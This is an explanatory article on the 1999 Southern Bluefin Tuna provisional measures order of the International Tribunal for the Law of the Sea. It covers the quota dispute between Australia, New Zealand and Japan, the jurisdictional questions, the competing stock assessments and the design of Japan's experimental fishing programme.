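# The Southern Bluefin Tuna order of 1999: halting Japan's experimental fishing under scientific uncertainty

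## What was the dispute, and how could a tribunal step in before the case was heard?

The Southern Bluefin Tuna cases were two linked lawsuits that Australia and New Zealand brought against Japan in July 1999. The two countries wanted Japan to stop its "experimental fishing programme", under which it caught more southern bluefin tuna than its last agreed quota allowed. Japan described the extra catches as scientific research into the state of the stock. On 27 August 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a standing court in Hamburg, ordered all three countries to keep within their last agreed catches and to do no experimental fishing beyond them.

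The judges did this while admitting that they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence" before them (ITLOS, *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases*, 1999). Australia and New Zealand had sent the case itself to a separate panel of five arbitrators to decide, but only one had been appointed by the day of the order. A year later the full panel ruled that it had no power to hear the dispute, and revoked the order.

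### The fish and the quota

Southern bluefin tuna (*Thunnus maccoyii*) is a big, fast fish of the open sea. It can live for forty years and weigh over 200 kilograms, and it probably does not breed before the age of eight, according to *What are Southern Bluefin Tuna (Thunnus maccoyii)*, a page from CCSBT, the commission that manages the species. Its only known breeding ground is in the Indian Ocean, south-east of Java. The young swim south along the Australian coast, and the adults range through the southern parts of the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific Oceans. Fishery managers treat them all as one stock, so a fish that a Japanese boat catches off South Africa is one fewer for Australia and New Zealand. Because the fish mature so late, heavy fishing of juveniles reduces the number of breeding adults only years later. The fish sells for a high price, mostly because of demand for sashimi in Japan,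 according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin tuna catch* (2025).

Japan began fishing the stock in the 1950s with longlines, which are long lines of baited hooks, and Australia soon joined in, mainly netting juveniles near its coast. As Hayashi, in *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases*, recounts, the world catch peaked in 1961 at more than 81,000 tonnes. (Hayashi, a law professor in Tokyo, was one of five Japanese professors who signed a legal memorandum for Japan in the case, though much of the chronology in the article comes from Australia's and New Zealand's own filings.) Japan's catch then fell sharply. In 1985 Australia, Japan and New Zealand informally agreed a total allowable catch, a yearly limit on what all of them together could take, and divided it into national allocations. They cut it every year until 1989 and then left it alone.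 In tonnes:

| Years | Total | Japan | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 38,650 | 23,150 | 14,500 | 1,000 |
| 1989 to 1997 | 11,750 | 6,065 | 5,265 | 420 |
| 1998 and 1999 | no agreement | – | – | – |

The three states turned this arrangement into a treaty in May 1993, and it came into force a year later. The *Convention for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (the 1993 Convention) set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), whose main task is to set the total allowable catch and each member's share. These decisions bind the members, but article 7 gives each member one vote and requires "a unanimous vote of the Parties present", so any one of them could block a new limit.

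For a few years this did not matter, because the Commission kept renewing the 1989 catch limits. It also set a goal of restoring the breeding stock to its 1980 level by 2020. Then the members' scientists began to disagree about the state of the stock. Japan believed that the stock was recovering and that the Commission could raise the limit and still meet the goal. Australia and New Zealand believed that the number of breeding fish was still falling, and New Zealand wanted a cut. Neither a rise nor a cut could get three votes, and the Commission agreed on no limit for 1998.

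The 1993 Convention does not say what happens when the members fail to agree on quotas. Australia and New Zealand argued that the members had accepted a duty to stay within the old quotas until they agreed on new ones. Japan answered that quotas exist only by consent, so no member could be bound by one it had not agreed to. On the text alone Japan had a fair point, since article 8 makes only the Commission's decisions binding, and the Commission had decided nothing for 1998. But on that reading, the unanimity rule, which protects each state from being outvoted, would also let any state escape the treaty's main obligation by blocking a decision.

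In May 1996 the Commission adopted principles for a programme of experimental fishing, in which extra catches would help reduce the uncertainty about the stock. The members had to design the programme together and all agree to it, and it could not endanger the 2020 goal. Japan made several proposals, but Australia and New Zealand rejected them, saying they did not meet those principles. In July 1998 Japan began a pilot programme alone, which took 1,464 tonnes on top of its old allocation of 6,065, an increase of almost a quarter. Japan said the other two had refused to consider its plans for a joint programme fairly. It also objected that, because there was no agreed catch limit at the start of 1998, Australia had declined to sign the agreement that would have let Japanese boats fish for other species in Australian waters and call at Australian ports.

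### Two treaties, and why the choice mattered

Besides the 1993 Convention, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the general treaty on the use of the oceans, also covered southern bluefin tuna. All three states had joined it by August 1996. UNCLOS lists the fish as a "highly migratory species" (United Nations, 1982). Under article 64, states that fish for such species have to cooperate, directly or through international bodies, to conserve them and make the best use of them. Articles 116 to 119 cover fishing on the high seas. They require each state to take the measures for its own fishing fleet that are needed to conserve stocks, and to aim to keep or restore them at the level that can produce the "maximum sustainable yield", roughly the largest catch that a stock can support year after year. They also protect the interests of coastal states and forbid discrimination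 against any state's fishermen.

These duties are broad, and none sets a catch limit. Japan argued that they were too general for one particular fishing programme to have breached them, and that the dispute was really about how to carry out the 1993 Convention. Australia and New Zealand replied that a state which fishes unilaterally from a depleted stock is failing to cooperate in conserving it, whatever a regional commission has or has not decided.

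Under the 1993 Convention, Australia and New Zealand could get a binding ruling only if Japan agreed to one. Article 16 requires members in dispute to consult and look for a peaceful solution, but a case can go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice only "with the consent in each case of all parties to the dispute".

Under UNCLOS, by contrast, if talks fail to settle a dispute between two members about the treaty's meaning or application, either can take the other to a court or tribunal for a binding decision. Article 287 lets each state choose its preferred forum in advance, and treats a state that has chosen none as having accepted arbitration under Annex VII of the treaty, before a panel formed for the one case. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had chosen none. Japan had therefore already consented to arbitration by joining UNCLOS, provided that the dispute really was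 about UNCLOS and that the parties had met the treaty's requirements on trying to settle first. Japan argued that neither condition was met.

In the summer of 1999 Japan offered mediation and then, on 14 July, arbitration under the 1993 Convention. Australia and New Zealand were willing to accept mediation if Japan stopped its experimental fishing by 5 July and the mediator worked to a reasonably quick timetable, but Japan would not accept those terms. The two sides disagreed less about involving a third party than about whether Japan should stop the fishing in the meantime.

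### Article 290: measures before a judgment

Arbitration is slow to start because the parties must first choose their arbitrators. Australia and New Zealand named theirs at once, Japan named one in September 1999, and the three states agreed on the remaining three only after the Tribunal had made its order. Japan's boats had been fishing since 1 June. Unless a tribunal could act in the interval, a state could finish the disputed activity before anyone had the authority to rule on it.

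Article 290 of UNCLOS covers this interval by allowing "provisional measures", which ITLOS's *Tribunal Prescribes Provisional Measures* (1999) describes as an interim injunction, a binding order that holds until a court has decided the case. Under paragraph 1, a court may order whatever measures it thinks fit, either to protect each side's rights until the final decision "or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment". On this wording, a threat of serious harm to the sea is enough, even if no party can show that its own rights are about to be harmed.

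Paragraph 1 applies when a court already has the case, while paragraph 5 covers cases like this one, where the arbitrators are not yet in place. The state that wants measures first sends its request to the other side, and the two have two weeks to agree on a court to hear it. If they do not agree, the request can go to ITLOS, which may order measures if the future panel appears *prima facie* (on a first look) to have jurisdiction and the situation is too urgent to wait until the panel can act.

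Under the article, the court does not have to decide who is likely to win or see proof that the harm will happen. The arbitral panel need only appear to have jurisdiction, so the court can issue an order in a case that the panel later finds it has no power to hear. The drafters included several safeguards. A court can act only when a party asks, and only after hearing the other side. It can change or withdraw its measures once circumstances change. Once the arbitrators are in place, they may modify, revoke or affirm whatever ITLOS ordered. Until then, under paragraph 6, the parties "shall comply promptly" with the measures.

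Australia and New Zealand put their request to Japan on 15 July, in the same documents that started the arbitration, and applied to the Tribunal in Hamburg as soon as the two weeks had run out. Most of the dates below come from Hayashi and from the Tribunal's case page, ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)*.

- **10 July 1998:** Japan begins its pilot programme of experimental fishing.
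- **31 August 1998:** The pilot ends. Australia and New Zealand formally notify Japan of a dispute.
- **9 November 1998:** The three states hold their first consultations under the 1993 Convention.
- **December 1998:** Negotiations open, and the states set up a working group to design a joint programme with help from independent scientists.
- **February to May 1999:** The working group meets several times without reaching agreement.
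- **1 June 1999:** Japan resumes experimental fishing.
- **14 July 1999:** Japan offers arbitration under the 1993 Convention.
- **15 July 1999:** Australia and New Zealand start arbitration under Annex VII of UNCLOS.
- **30 July 1999:** Both ask ITLOS for provisional measures.
- **9 August 1999:** Japan files its response and a counter-request.
- **18 to 20 August 1999:** The Tribunal hears the parties.
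- **27 August 1999:** The Tribunal makes its order.
- **May 2000:** The arbitrators hear argument in Washington on whether they have jurisdiction.
- **4 August 2000:** The arbitrators decide that they do not, as Scoop's *Southern Blue Fin Tuna Case* reported.

### What each side asked for

Australia and New Zealand asked the arbitrators for a final ruling that Japan had broken articles 64 and 116 to 119, a ban on further experimental fishing without their agreement, and their legal costs. They also asked ITLOS for five interim measures while the arbitration was pending.

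Australia and New Zealand first asked that Japan immediately stop its unilateral experimental fishing. They also asked that Japan keep each year to its last agreed allocation, less the fish it had already taken in the experiments of 1998 and 1999. Subtracting the pilot catch alone would have cut its limit for a year from 6,065 tonnes to 4,601. The remaining three requests applied to all the parties. Each was to fish consistently with the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm; to do nothing that might aggravate the dispute; and to do nothing that might hinder carrying out the arbitrators' eventual decision.

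Japan first asked the Tribunal to refuse the whole request. It argued that the disagreement was scientific rather than legal, and that if any treaty governed it, it was the 1993 Convention. It also accused Australia and New Zealand of bad faith in breaking off the talks on a joint programme.

Japan added a request of its own in case the Tribunal found that it could act. It asked the judges to order Australia and New Zealand to resume negotiations for six months, to reach consensus on a continued experimental programme and on a total catch and national allocations for 2000. Any remaining disagreement would go to the panel of independent scientists "for their resolution". Japan proposed no limit on anyone's catch in the meantime, although six months from late August would have ended before the following June, the month in which the 1999 fishing had begun.

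Japan could point out that the parties had already brought these scientists in, but its counter-request seems to have gone further than what the three had agreed in December 1998. Under those terms, as Hayashi reports them, the parties could invite the scientists to adjudicate in "completing the Working Group's advice to the Commission", and the Commission would still have had to vote unanimously on whatever they advised. Japan was now asking that the scientists settle the remaining disagreements themselves, and on a literal reading these included how many tonnes each country should get. That is only partly a scientific question, because under the 1993 Convention, the Commission must weigh several things when it divides up the catch: the evidence on the stock, the interests of the coastal states whose waters the fish pass through, and the interests of the states that have historically fished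 for them.

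## Why did the scientists disagree about whether the stock was recovering?

Scientists from Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed on a good deal. The reports of the Commission's Scientific Committee, on which they all sat, described the parental biomass (the total weight of fish old enough to breed) as "at historically low levels" and a "cause for serious biological concern". James Crawford, the Cambridge law professor who argued the science for Australia, quoted these phrases to the judges in Hamburg on 18 August 1999 and listed four more points of agreement (ITLOS, 1999). Boats were killing more juveniles, which would leave fewer fish to breed later. Countries outside the Commission were catching more. Any forecast twenty years ahead would cover a very wide range, and the forecasts made between 1982 and 1993 had been too optimistic.

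William Campbell, Australia's official representative in the case, put the breeding stock at roughly 6 to 12 per cent of its size before fishing began. He said a common benchmark treats anything under 20 per cent as serious overfishing. He put recruitment, the number of young fish that join the stock each year, at about a third of its 1960s level. These figures came from one side, though Campbell said the whole Scientific Committee accepted the recruitment estimate.

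The Committee also thought the 1980 level, which the Commission aimed to restore by 2020, was roughly the lowest safe level, because recruitment might drop suddenly if the stock fell below it. The scientists could not agree on whether the stock would reach that level.

### Forecasts from 20 to 79 per cent

In *The Other Australia/Japan Dispute on Living Marine Resources*, Serdy, who worked on Australia's legal team in the case, traces the argument back to 1989. Australian and Japanese scientists each projected the size of the breeding stock that year, assuming unchanged quotas. All the Japanese projections showed the stock growing, while the Australian ones were mixed, depending on whether recruitment returned to its average or stayed at its recent low. The Japanese scientists accused the Australians of deliberate pessimism, and the Australians replied that the recovery Japan projected depended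 on optimistic assumptions about recruitment.

Both sides used virtual population analysis, which estimates how many fish were once alive by adding an allowance for natural deaths to the number caught from each year's births. This works well for fish born long ago, since most of them are already dead. For younger fish, the scientists also needed a sign of how many were still in the sea, and they used the catch rates of commercial boats. They then projected the stock forward, assuming a certain catch each year and a certain number of young for each tonne of parents. An early error grows in these projections because, as Crawford put it in the afternoon transcript from ITLOS, the predicted fish "breed even more predicted fish".

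Each of these steps involves choices, and the Scientific Committee had agreed on 216 combinations of them. Each country's scientists then decided how much weight to give each combination. According to the report of the Commission's September 1996 meeting, which Serdy cites, Japan put the stock's chance of reaching its 1980 level by 2020 at 79 per cent, Australia at 36 per cent and New Zealand at 29 per cent. When Japanese scientists changed the structure of their model slightly, their figure fell to 20 per cent.

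Japan had given high weight to only 24 of the 216 combinations, and its forecast rested on 12 of those. It left out the other 192 because it thought them implausible. This was reasonable in principle, since adding bad models to an average does not improve it. But no other member thought the 192 implausible, and Australia objected that the result was not robust. The forecast fell from 79 to 20 per cent after a small change in the model, so it depended heavily on the choice of model, and Japan could not show from the data that its choice was right.

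Neither country had a good record of predicting the stock's recovery. In 1991 Australia predicted that the stock would recover in five years, and in 1995 Japan predicted a return to the 1980 level in three or four. By 1999 the stock had not reached that level. Australia became much more cautious after 1993, while Japan, according to Crawford, generally kept predicting a fast recovery.

### What a catch rate leaves out

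Longline boats record how many southern bluefin tuna they catch per 1,000 hooks, a rate called the catch per unit of effort. If the fish in one patch of sea become twice as dense, 1,000 hooks there should catch about twice as many, so the rate is a fair sign of the density of fish there.

To estimate the size of the stock, scientists add up the density over all the water where the fish live. They divide the ocean into squares five degrees on each side, about 550 kilometres from north to south, and treat each month separately. The sum is easy when boats fish in every square. But when boats stop visiting some squares, scientists have no density figure for them and must assume one.

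Japanese boats had stopped fishing many squares of the ocean. As catch rates fell, they concentrated on the grounds that had always been the most productive, and in 1993 the area they fished shrank sharply. Dropping the poorest squares raises the average catch rate even if the stock has not grown. In the early 1990s the boats were catching more young fish per hook, and the three countries' scientists concluded in 1994 that they interpreted this increase so differently mainly because of the squares the boats no longer fished.

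They used two extreme assumptions to mark out the possibilities:

- **Constant squares:** the unfished squares hold as many fish as the fished ones. This would be true if captains fished at random.
- **Variable squares:** the unfished squares hold no fish at all. This stands for captains who know exactly where the fish are.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose boats once caught 4 fish per 1,000 hooks in each of ten squares. Some years later they fish only four of those squares and catch 5 per 1,000 hooks in each.

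| | Fished squares | Unfished squares | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10 × 4 = 40 | none | 40 | – |
| Later, constant squares | 4 × 5 = 20 | 6 × 5 = 30 | 50 | up 25% |
| Later, variable squares | 4 × 5 = 20 | 6 × 0 = 0 | 20 | down 50% |

The catch records are the same in both of the later rows, yet the stock has grown by a quarter in one and halved in the other. The scientists used R for the ratio of fish density in the unfished squares to density in the fished ones. In this example the later total is 20 + 30R, so the stock has grown from its original 40 if R is above two-thirds and shrunk if R is below it. Further analysis of the old catch records cannot show which happened, because nobody was fishing in the abandoned squares.

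Neither extreme is likely to be true. Even a captain with perfect knowledge would skip a square that was worse than the others, whether or not it was empty. The Committee had a method in between, which estimated each missing square from its neighbours, and Crawford showed the judges a chart on which both Australia and Japan gave this method the most weight. He also argued that open-sea fish tend to crowd together when there are few of them, so a depleted stock should be closer to variable squares and an untouched one closer to constant squares. Serdy points to evidence that is awkward for Japan, whose own fleet was reluctant to fish in the unfished squares because it expected to catch less there.

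Catch rates can also mislead when boats become better at catching fish. By 1999 captains had satellite positioning, satellite readings of sea surface temperature and better gear, but the tuna calculations treated 1,000 hooks in 1999 as equal to 1,000 hooks in 1969. Crawford compared this with the northern cod off Canada, where a later estimate put the growth in boats' fishing power at about 3 per cent a year. Ten years of that growth would turn the 25 per cent rise in the invented example into a fall of about 7 per cent, even on constant squares.

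The cod had collapsed as a commercial stock in 1992, after seven forecasts in the 1980s had all predicted a quick recovery. Japan's counsel, Robert Greig, answered that Jean-Jacques Maguire, who co-wrote the article from which Crawford took his chart, had also reviewed the tuna science and supported Japan's experimental fishing. This was a fair reply to the idea that the tuna were about to collapse as the cod had, but it did not address the point about fishing power, which would bias the tuna figures whether or not a collapse was near.

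### Japan's case

Japan argued before the Tribunal that the missing squares were a major source of the uncertainty, and that this uncertainty had paralysed the Commission. Without agreement on the state of the stock, its members could not offer a realistic quota to Indonesia, South Korea and Taiwan, whose boats were taking a growing share. According to the ITLOS transcript of 19 August, Greig called variable squares an "extreme assumption". He said it applied to months as well as places, and so implied that all the tuna in a square swam away as soon as the commercial season there ended.

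Greig also cited Japan's 1998 pilot programme, which had found fish where variable squares predicted none. He told the judges that if New Zealand put the pilot's results into its own calculations, it would find that the stock had a 96 per cent chance of reaching its 1980 level by 2020. In Japan's projection using those results, the breeding stock rose to more than double its 1980 level before 2020.

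Japan's best support came from four scientists whom all three countries had chosen. In 1998 the Commission had asked Maguire, Robert Mohn, Patrick Sullivan and Syoiti Tanaka to review how its Scientific Committee worked. They thought the Committee's process "cannot be described as scientifically neutral", since its members took part as national representatives. They also concluded that the existing data could not settle the matter and that only fishing in the unfished areas was likely to do so soon. CCSBT's *Report of the 1998 Peer Review Panel* (1998) also recommended giving the Commission fewer and clearer scenarios, and criticised lumping together all fish aged 12 and over, which added needless uncertainty.

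Greig reminded the judges that in 1988 the scientists had said the only safe catch was zero, and he asked how much needless economic damage would have followed if governments had listened. He did not mention that Japan's own scientists had joined in that advice. Serdy records that governments responded by cutting the total quota by about half that year, so the stock's survival since then does not show that the warning was wrong.

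### How much the empty squares mattered

Australia replied that nobody had claimed the unfished squares were empty. Its scientists used variable squares as a lower bound, alongside the other options. Douglas Butterworth, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town who advised Japan in the case, accepted in a 2003 article with two colleagues that the assumption was meant as a lower bound. Finding fish in those squares therefore did not contradict Australia's view. The number of fish there still mattered, because New Zealand in particular gave variable squares a good deal of weight.

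Tom Polacheck, a scientist on Australia's team, later calculated what the chance of recovery would be if Japan were completely right about the squares. By his figures, which Serdy reports, Australia's scientists would have put it at 36 per cent and New Zealand's at 40 per cent, using the 1998 assessment and assuming constant squares. Japan's estimate that year was nearly 70 per cent. So even a perfect experiment with the result most favourable to Japan would have closed only part of the gap, and the other two countries would still have thought that the stock would probably miss the goal. Polacheck's figures come from an interested party, and they are very hard to reconcile with Greig's 96 per cent for New Zealand. Greig did not explain in his speech how he got that number from the pilot's results.

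Sachiko Tsuji, of Japan's National Research Institute of Far Seas Fisheries, estimated that about two-thirds of the overall uncertainty came from the interpretation of catch rates. Even so, the empty squares may not have been the main cause of the dispute. Uncertainty that affects every forecast does not explain why one country's forecast is twice as high as another's, and Polacheck argued that Australia and Japan had given the different interpretations of the catch rates quite similar weights.

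Much of the remaining disagreement was over how to treat the oldest fish. Scientists put all tuna aged 12 and over into a single "plus group", which covers some 28 years of births. In many species such a group holds only the few old fish left, but if southern bluefin mature at about 12, as Australia thought, it holds the entire breeding stock. Australian research had recently made it possible to tell a tuna's age accurately, and samples from 1994–95 and 1996–97 showed mostly fish of around 20 or more, with few between 12 and 18. Australia took this to mean that the breeders were ageing and that too few young adults were replacing them.

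Japan counted the fish as adults from the age of 8, as the Scientific Committee had previously done. Greig said that on this count the number of breeders had begun to rise in 1994. He argued that moving the age to 12 only postponed the upturn by four years, since the 8-year-olds of 1999 would be 12 in 2003. He called the change a "statistical sleight of hand" and said that the phrase "historically low levels" depended on it. The four independent scientists thought that using one age consistently mattered more than which age was chosen.

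Greig's argument depended on the 8-year-olds living to 12, which Australia doubted. The fish born from 1987 to 1991 had started out in high numbers, after Australia cut its catch of juveniles and the three countries lowered their quotas. But Crawford's charts showed that longliners then caught so many of them that most of these year classes ended up no larger than the poor ones of the early 1980s. He acknowledged that the fish born in 1990 and 1991 still had some potential, so Japan's upturn was still possible if the boats left enough of them alive.

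Crawford's most damaging point was also his most technical, and he told the judges that he still did not think he understood it. A model that cannot reproduce past catches and catch rates is a poor guide to the future, and Crawford said the models that gave a high chance of recovery fitted the past data worst. Australian scientists had published a method of correcting for this. When they applied it, all three countries' estimates of the chance of recovery fell, and recovery became unlikely on every estimate. Butterworth accused the Australian scientists of "wishing away" data that did not suit them. Crawford answered that Japanese scientists had used some of the same alternative treatments of the plus group, and had offered no other way of dealing with the poor fit.

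### John Beddington's evidence

Australia and New Zealand called one expert witness, John Beddington, a fisheries scientist at Imperial College London. Before Beddington gave his main evidence, Matthew Slater, another of Japan's lawyers, questioned him about his independence. Beddington said that Australia had first contacted him in mid-July, after the arbitration had started, and had sent him most of his documents. He had not worked on computer models of fish stocks for about ten years. He said that nobody had told him what to write, though he had asked Polacheck to clarify points he did not understand.

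Crawford then asked Beddington about the six agreed points, and he accepted five without reservation. On the sixth, that earlier forecasts had been too optimistic, he raised what he called an academic quibble. Nobody knows the true size of the stock, he said, so the old forecasts can only be called too high in comparison with the newer ones. Asked what he would advise a government to do, he said the stock was "in an extremely poor state" and that he would cut catches and not raise them again until there was clear evidence of recovery. He said this advice did not rest on the precautionary principle, and that he would expect a deeper cut if he applied that as well.

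Beddington also disputed Butterworth's interpretation of a graph in Butterworth's own report, which plotted the number of young fish against the size of the breeding stock that produced them. Butterworth took it to show that most of the fall in the number of young fish had already happened. Beddington pointed to the latest years, at the bottom left of the graph, where the number of young fish was still declining in step with the breeding stock, and said he did not understand how Butterworth could reach that conclusion. If Beddington was right, each further loss of breeding fish would reduce the number of young fish.

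In his report, he had written only that the breeding stock had a "substantial" chance of missing the 2020 goal if catches stayed at 1997 levels. Unlike the three delegations, he gave the judges no percentage.

In cross-examination, Slater concentrated on what Beddington had not studied. Beddington had read the independent scientists' report and respected them, but did not know in any detail what they had done. He had looked only briefly at the working group's meetings on a joint programme. He had already said that he had not reviewed the results of Japan's 1998 pilot in detail, so he could not test Greig's figure of 96 per cent. Australia mainly caught juveniles, and Beddington agreed with Slater that a tonne of them contains more fish than a tonne of adults. He added that a precautionary approach would protect both.

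Greig overstated this evidence the next day. He told the judges that Beddington had testified that the proper age of maturity was 8 to 10. In the transcript, Beddington said only that a fish caught at four will never "grow to be aged eight or ten and become sexually mature". Most of the cross-examination did not challenge Beddington's main advice, because it rested on points that the three countries' scientists had already accepted in the Committee. He was less enthusiastic than Japan about its experimental fishing. He thought it would reduce the uncertainty, but not by "a great deal". When Slater had finished, Crawford invited the judges to question Beddington, but they had no questions.

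## What was the experimental fishing programme, and could it answer its own question?

Japan first sought the extra fish as ordinary quota, proposing at a Commission meeting in 1995 to raise the total allowable catch by 6,000 tonnes, or more than half. Australia and New Zealand would not agree. At a special meeting that October, Japan proposed an experimental quota instead, also of 6,000 tonnes. Campbell, who gave the judges this history in the ITLOS transcript of 18 August 1999, added that Japan had offered to reduce the experimental quota if the others raised the ordinary one by the same amount.

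This is odd for an experiment, because the number of fish a study needs depends on the question and the precision required, not on how many fish boats may catch for sale elsewhere. Campbell concluded that the research was commercial fishing in disguise. He was speaking for one side, and the programme Japan announced in 1998 was only a third of the size, so the 1995 proposal does not settle the later one's purpose. It helps explain why Australia and New Zealand distrusted what came after.

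### The criteria of 1996

The principles that the Commission adopted in May 1996 allowed catches above the limit where the members agreed that "the risks of such removals are outweighed by the benefits". Serdy lists requirements that the programme be jointly designed, protect the stock's recovery, and produce scientifically valid and meaningful results. The members also had to agree beforehand how they would use those results. One principle, that commercial fishing boats should be able to carry out the programme, favoured Japan.

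Greig told the judges that Japan's programme met six of the seven criteria and missed only the one requiring consent. Crawford replied that the joint working group of 1999 had failed to resolve five of the six matters before it, which he took as a sign that Japan had not met the criteria. That does not quite follow, because a programme can be sound on a point that its critics refuse to accept. But Greig's count is too generous, because several of the other criteria also depended on consent. The members had to weigh the risks, design the experiment and settle the use of the results together, so a country acting alone could do none of these as the principles required.

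### How much Japan meant to catch

In February 1998 Japan refused to renew the old catch limit and announced a three-year programme of its own, at 2,010 tonnes a year. It began with a smaller pilot that summer. The figures that the three countries discussed over these years were:

| Date | Proposal or catch | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Japan's request, as quota or as research catch | 6,000 |
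| February 1998 | Japan's announced programme, per year | 2,010 |
| July–August 1998 | Pilot, as planned | 1,400 |
| July–August 1998 | Pilot, catch above Japan's old allocation | 1,464 |
| Spring 1999 | Joint programme that Australia and New Zealand would consider | 1,200–1,500 |
| 26 May 1999 | Japan's last offer of a joint programme | 1,800, give or take 20% |
| From 1 June 1999 | Japan's own programme, as expected | 2,000, give or take 20% |
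| 1999 | Japan's own programme, final figure | 2,198 |

The 1999 catch added 36 per cent to Japan's old allocation. Japan planned to go on in 2000 and to finish in August 2001.

Campbell called the offer of 26 May an ultimatum. He said Japan's delegation had come to Canberra with a package it could not change. By his account, Australia and New Zealand could agree by 31 May to about 1,800 tonnes, or Japan would start on 1 June with about 2,000. A Japanese official's written declaration described the same visit as a last effort at compromise. The two sides were close on tonnage, since the bottom of Japan's range was 1,440 tonnes and Australia and New Zealand had been willing to consider 1,500. But if 1,800 tonnes was enough for the science, it is hard to see why Japan would need 2,000 if they refused. A joint programme might have needed less fishing by Japanese boats, but the increase looks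 more like a bargaining move than a statistical requirement.

Australia and New Zealand also wanted a firm cap on the catch, and Campbell complained that Japan now called a cap unscientific. Japan had a point. An experiment of this kind fixes the number of hooks and measures how many fish they catch, so nobody can know the tonnage in advance. If the boats stopped on reaching a cap, they would leave some squares unsampled. Without a cap, however, the catch would exceed the planned tonnage whenever the fish were more plentiful than expected.

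### What the boats did

Much of the published writing on the programme is by people who worked on the case. Serdy and Polacheck, who published a critique of the programme in 2002, worked on Australia's side. Donald Morgan, who later criticised the Tribunal's order, was one of Japan's advocates.

To address the problem of the missing squares, boats would set longlines in places and months that the commercial fleet no longer fished, and record how many tuna they caught per 1,000 hooks. Scientists could then compare that rate with the rate on the commercial grounds to estimate R, the relative density of the unfished squares. Greig told the judges that this needed several years of consistent data, because catch rates also vary for natural reasons.

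Australia showed the judges a chart on which 76 per cent of the 1998 fishing took place in areas that commercial boats already used. In the ITLOS transcript of 19 August, Greig called this highly misleading, because the experimental boats had fished there out of season. Kazuhiko Togo, Japan's official representative, said that all the fishing took place in months or locations that the commercial fleet did not use. Both accounts can be true, in which case about three-quarters of the pilot tested whether tuna stay on the known grounds after the commercial boats leave, and only about a quarter tested places the fleet had abandoned altogether.

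Much of that quarter was still close to the known grounds. The programme's critics calculated that only 3 per cent of the 1998 effort was 120 nautical miles or more away. A five-degree square measures 300 nautical miles from north to south, so a boat could be in an "unfished" square and still be close to places where captains expected to find fish. Crawford told the judges that Japan had fished at the edges of the unfished areas, in time as well as in space.

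The effect is easiest to see with the invented fleet used earlier to explain the squares. In that example, the stock had grown if R was above two-thirds. Suppose that in the nearest quarter of the abandoned water, tuna are 80 per cent as dense as on the fishing grounds, and in the rest they are 20 per cent as dense.

- **True ratio:** R = (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.75 × 0.2) = 0.35, so the stock has fallen from 40 to 30.5.
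- **Simple average with 97 per cent of the hooks in the near part:** R = (0.97 × 0.8) + (0.03 × 0.2) = 0.78, so the stock seems to have grown from 40 to about 43.5.

Weighting each part by its area would avoid this error, but the estimate for three-quarters of the water would then depend on 3 per cent of the hooks.

### What the results could settle

A single tuna caught in an unfished square refutes the variable-squares assumption, and the pilot refuted it. This result was predictable, since the assumption was only a lower bound. The scientists needed to know where the truth lay between the two extremes. According to the ITLOS transcript, Crawford pointed out on the last day of the hearing that Japan's own analysis of the pilot did not fit constant squares either, as one would expect if the truth lay somewhere in between.

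Greig had a good answer to this. The independent scientists found that the in-between method produced almost the same trend as constant squares. If so, evidence against the lowest estimates would be quite useful, even if it did not determine R exactly. The main reason to doubt that the programme would have ended the dispute is Polacheck's calculation that most of the gap between the countries would remain even if the result wholly favoured Japan.

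The programme also did not address other disagreements, including how to treat the oldest fish. Crawford described its subject as "one aspect of one uncertainty" (ITLOS 1999, afternoon transcript of 18 August). He said it would not help with other questions, including the age at which the fish mature and the number of young they produce at low stock levels.

Australia also wanted to tag fish. Scientists release marked tuna, count how many the boats later return, and use the proportion to estimate how heavily the fleets are fishing the stock, without relying on commercial catch rates. Greig objected that tagging small fish takes many years to give results, and that no fisherman would release a large one worth 30,000 to 50,000 dollars. The independent scientists also expected a conventional tagging programme to achieve little, because nobody knew how many recovered tags the crews would report.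 Japan included a pilot tagging trial in its 1999 programme. The working group had agreed in outline on a joint programme with tagging and a survey independent of commercial catch rates, which could have told them more than the squares alone, but they never agreed on its details.

Like the applicants, Serge Garcia, a fisheries scientist at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, criticised the programme. Japan had sent him its plans before the 1998 pilot, and his reply contained some twenty criticisms. One was that observers should be on all the boats, while the plan provided for 20 per cent. This was a serious point because the results depended on crews accurately recording where they fished and what they caught. Crawford said that observers had actually covered 18 per cent.

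He also said that the letter had arrived five days before the fishing began, too late for Japan to act on it. Greig said it had arrived more than a month before and concerned an early draft, which Japan then changed. One of Japan's senior scientists, Suzuki, had answered it point by point, and Greig told the judges that Garcia was satisfied and did not write again. Not writing again is weak evidence that Garcia was satisfied. Whatever else Japan changed, it fell far short of the request for observers on every boat.

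Greig relied most heavily on a written statement to the Tribunal from the four independent scientists. He said it showed that the programme was necessary, scientifically sound and no threat of irreparable harm. The passages that he and Crawford read out are more careful. They describe a strong need for data from the fishing grounds and say that a fishing component "as generally outlined" in the working group's records appeared satisfactory in its statistical design. That supports the kind of experiment Japan was running but does not assess the programme as carried out. The statement also says that nobody could "confidently quantify the risks to the stocks" from the programme. Japan's lawyers had approached the scientists, and only Maguire signed, but the statement's main finding agrees with the review that the Commission had ordered in 1998.

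### Who would decide what the results meant?

A decision rule sets out in advance what managers will do with each possible result. For instance, the catch limit might rise by a stated amount if the density in the unfished squares is above one level, and fall if it is below another. The three countries had good reason to want such a rule, because their scientists had spent a decade drawing different conclusions from the same records. The pilot's results led to the same kind of disagreement. Greig drew his figure of 96 per cent from them, while Crawford said that they gave no basis for a better forecast, and that correcting for the models' poor fit cut the Japanese scientists' own estimate to 14 per cent.

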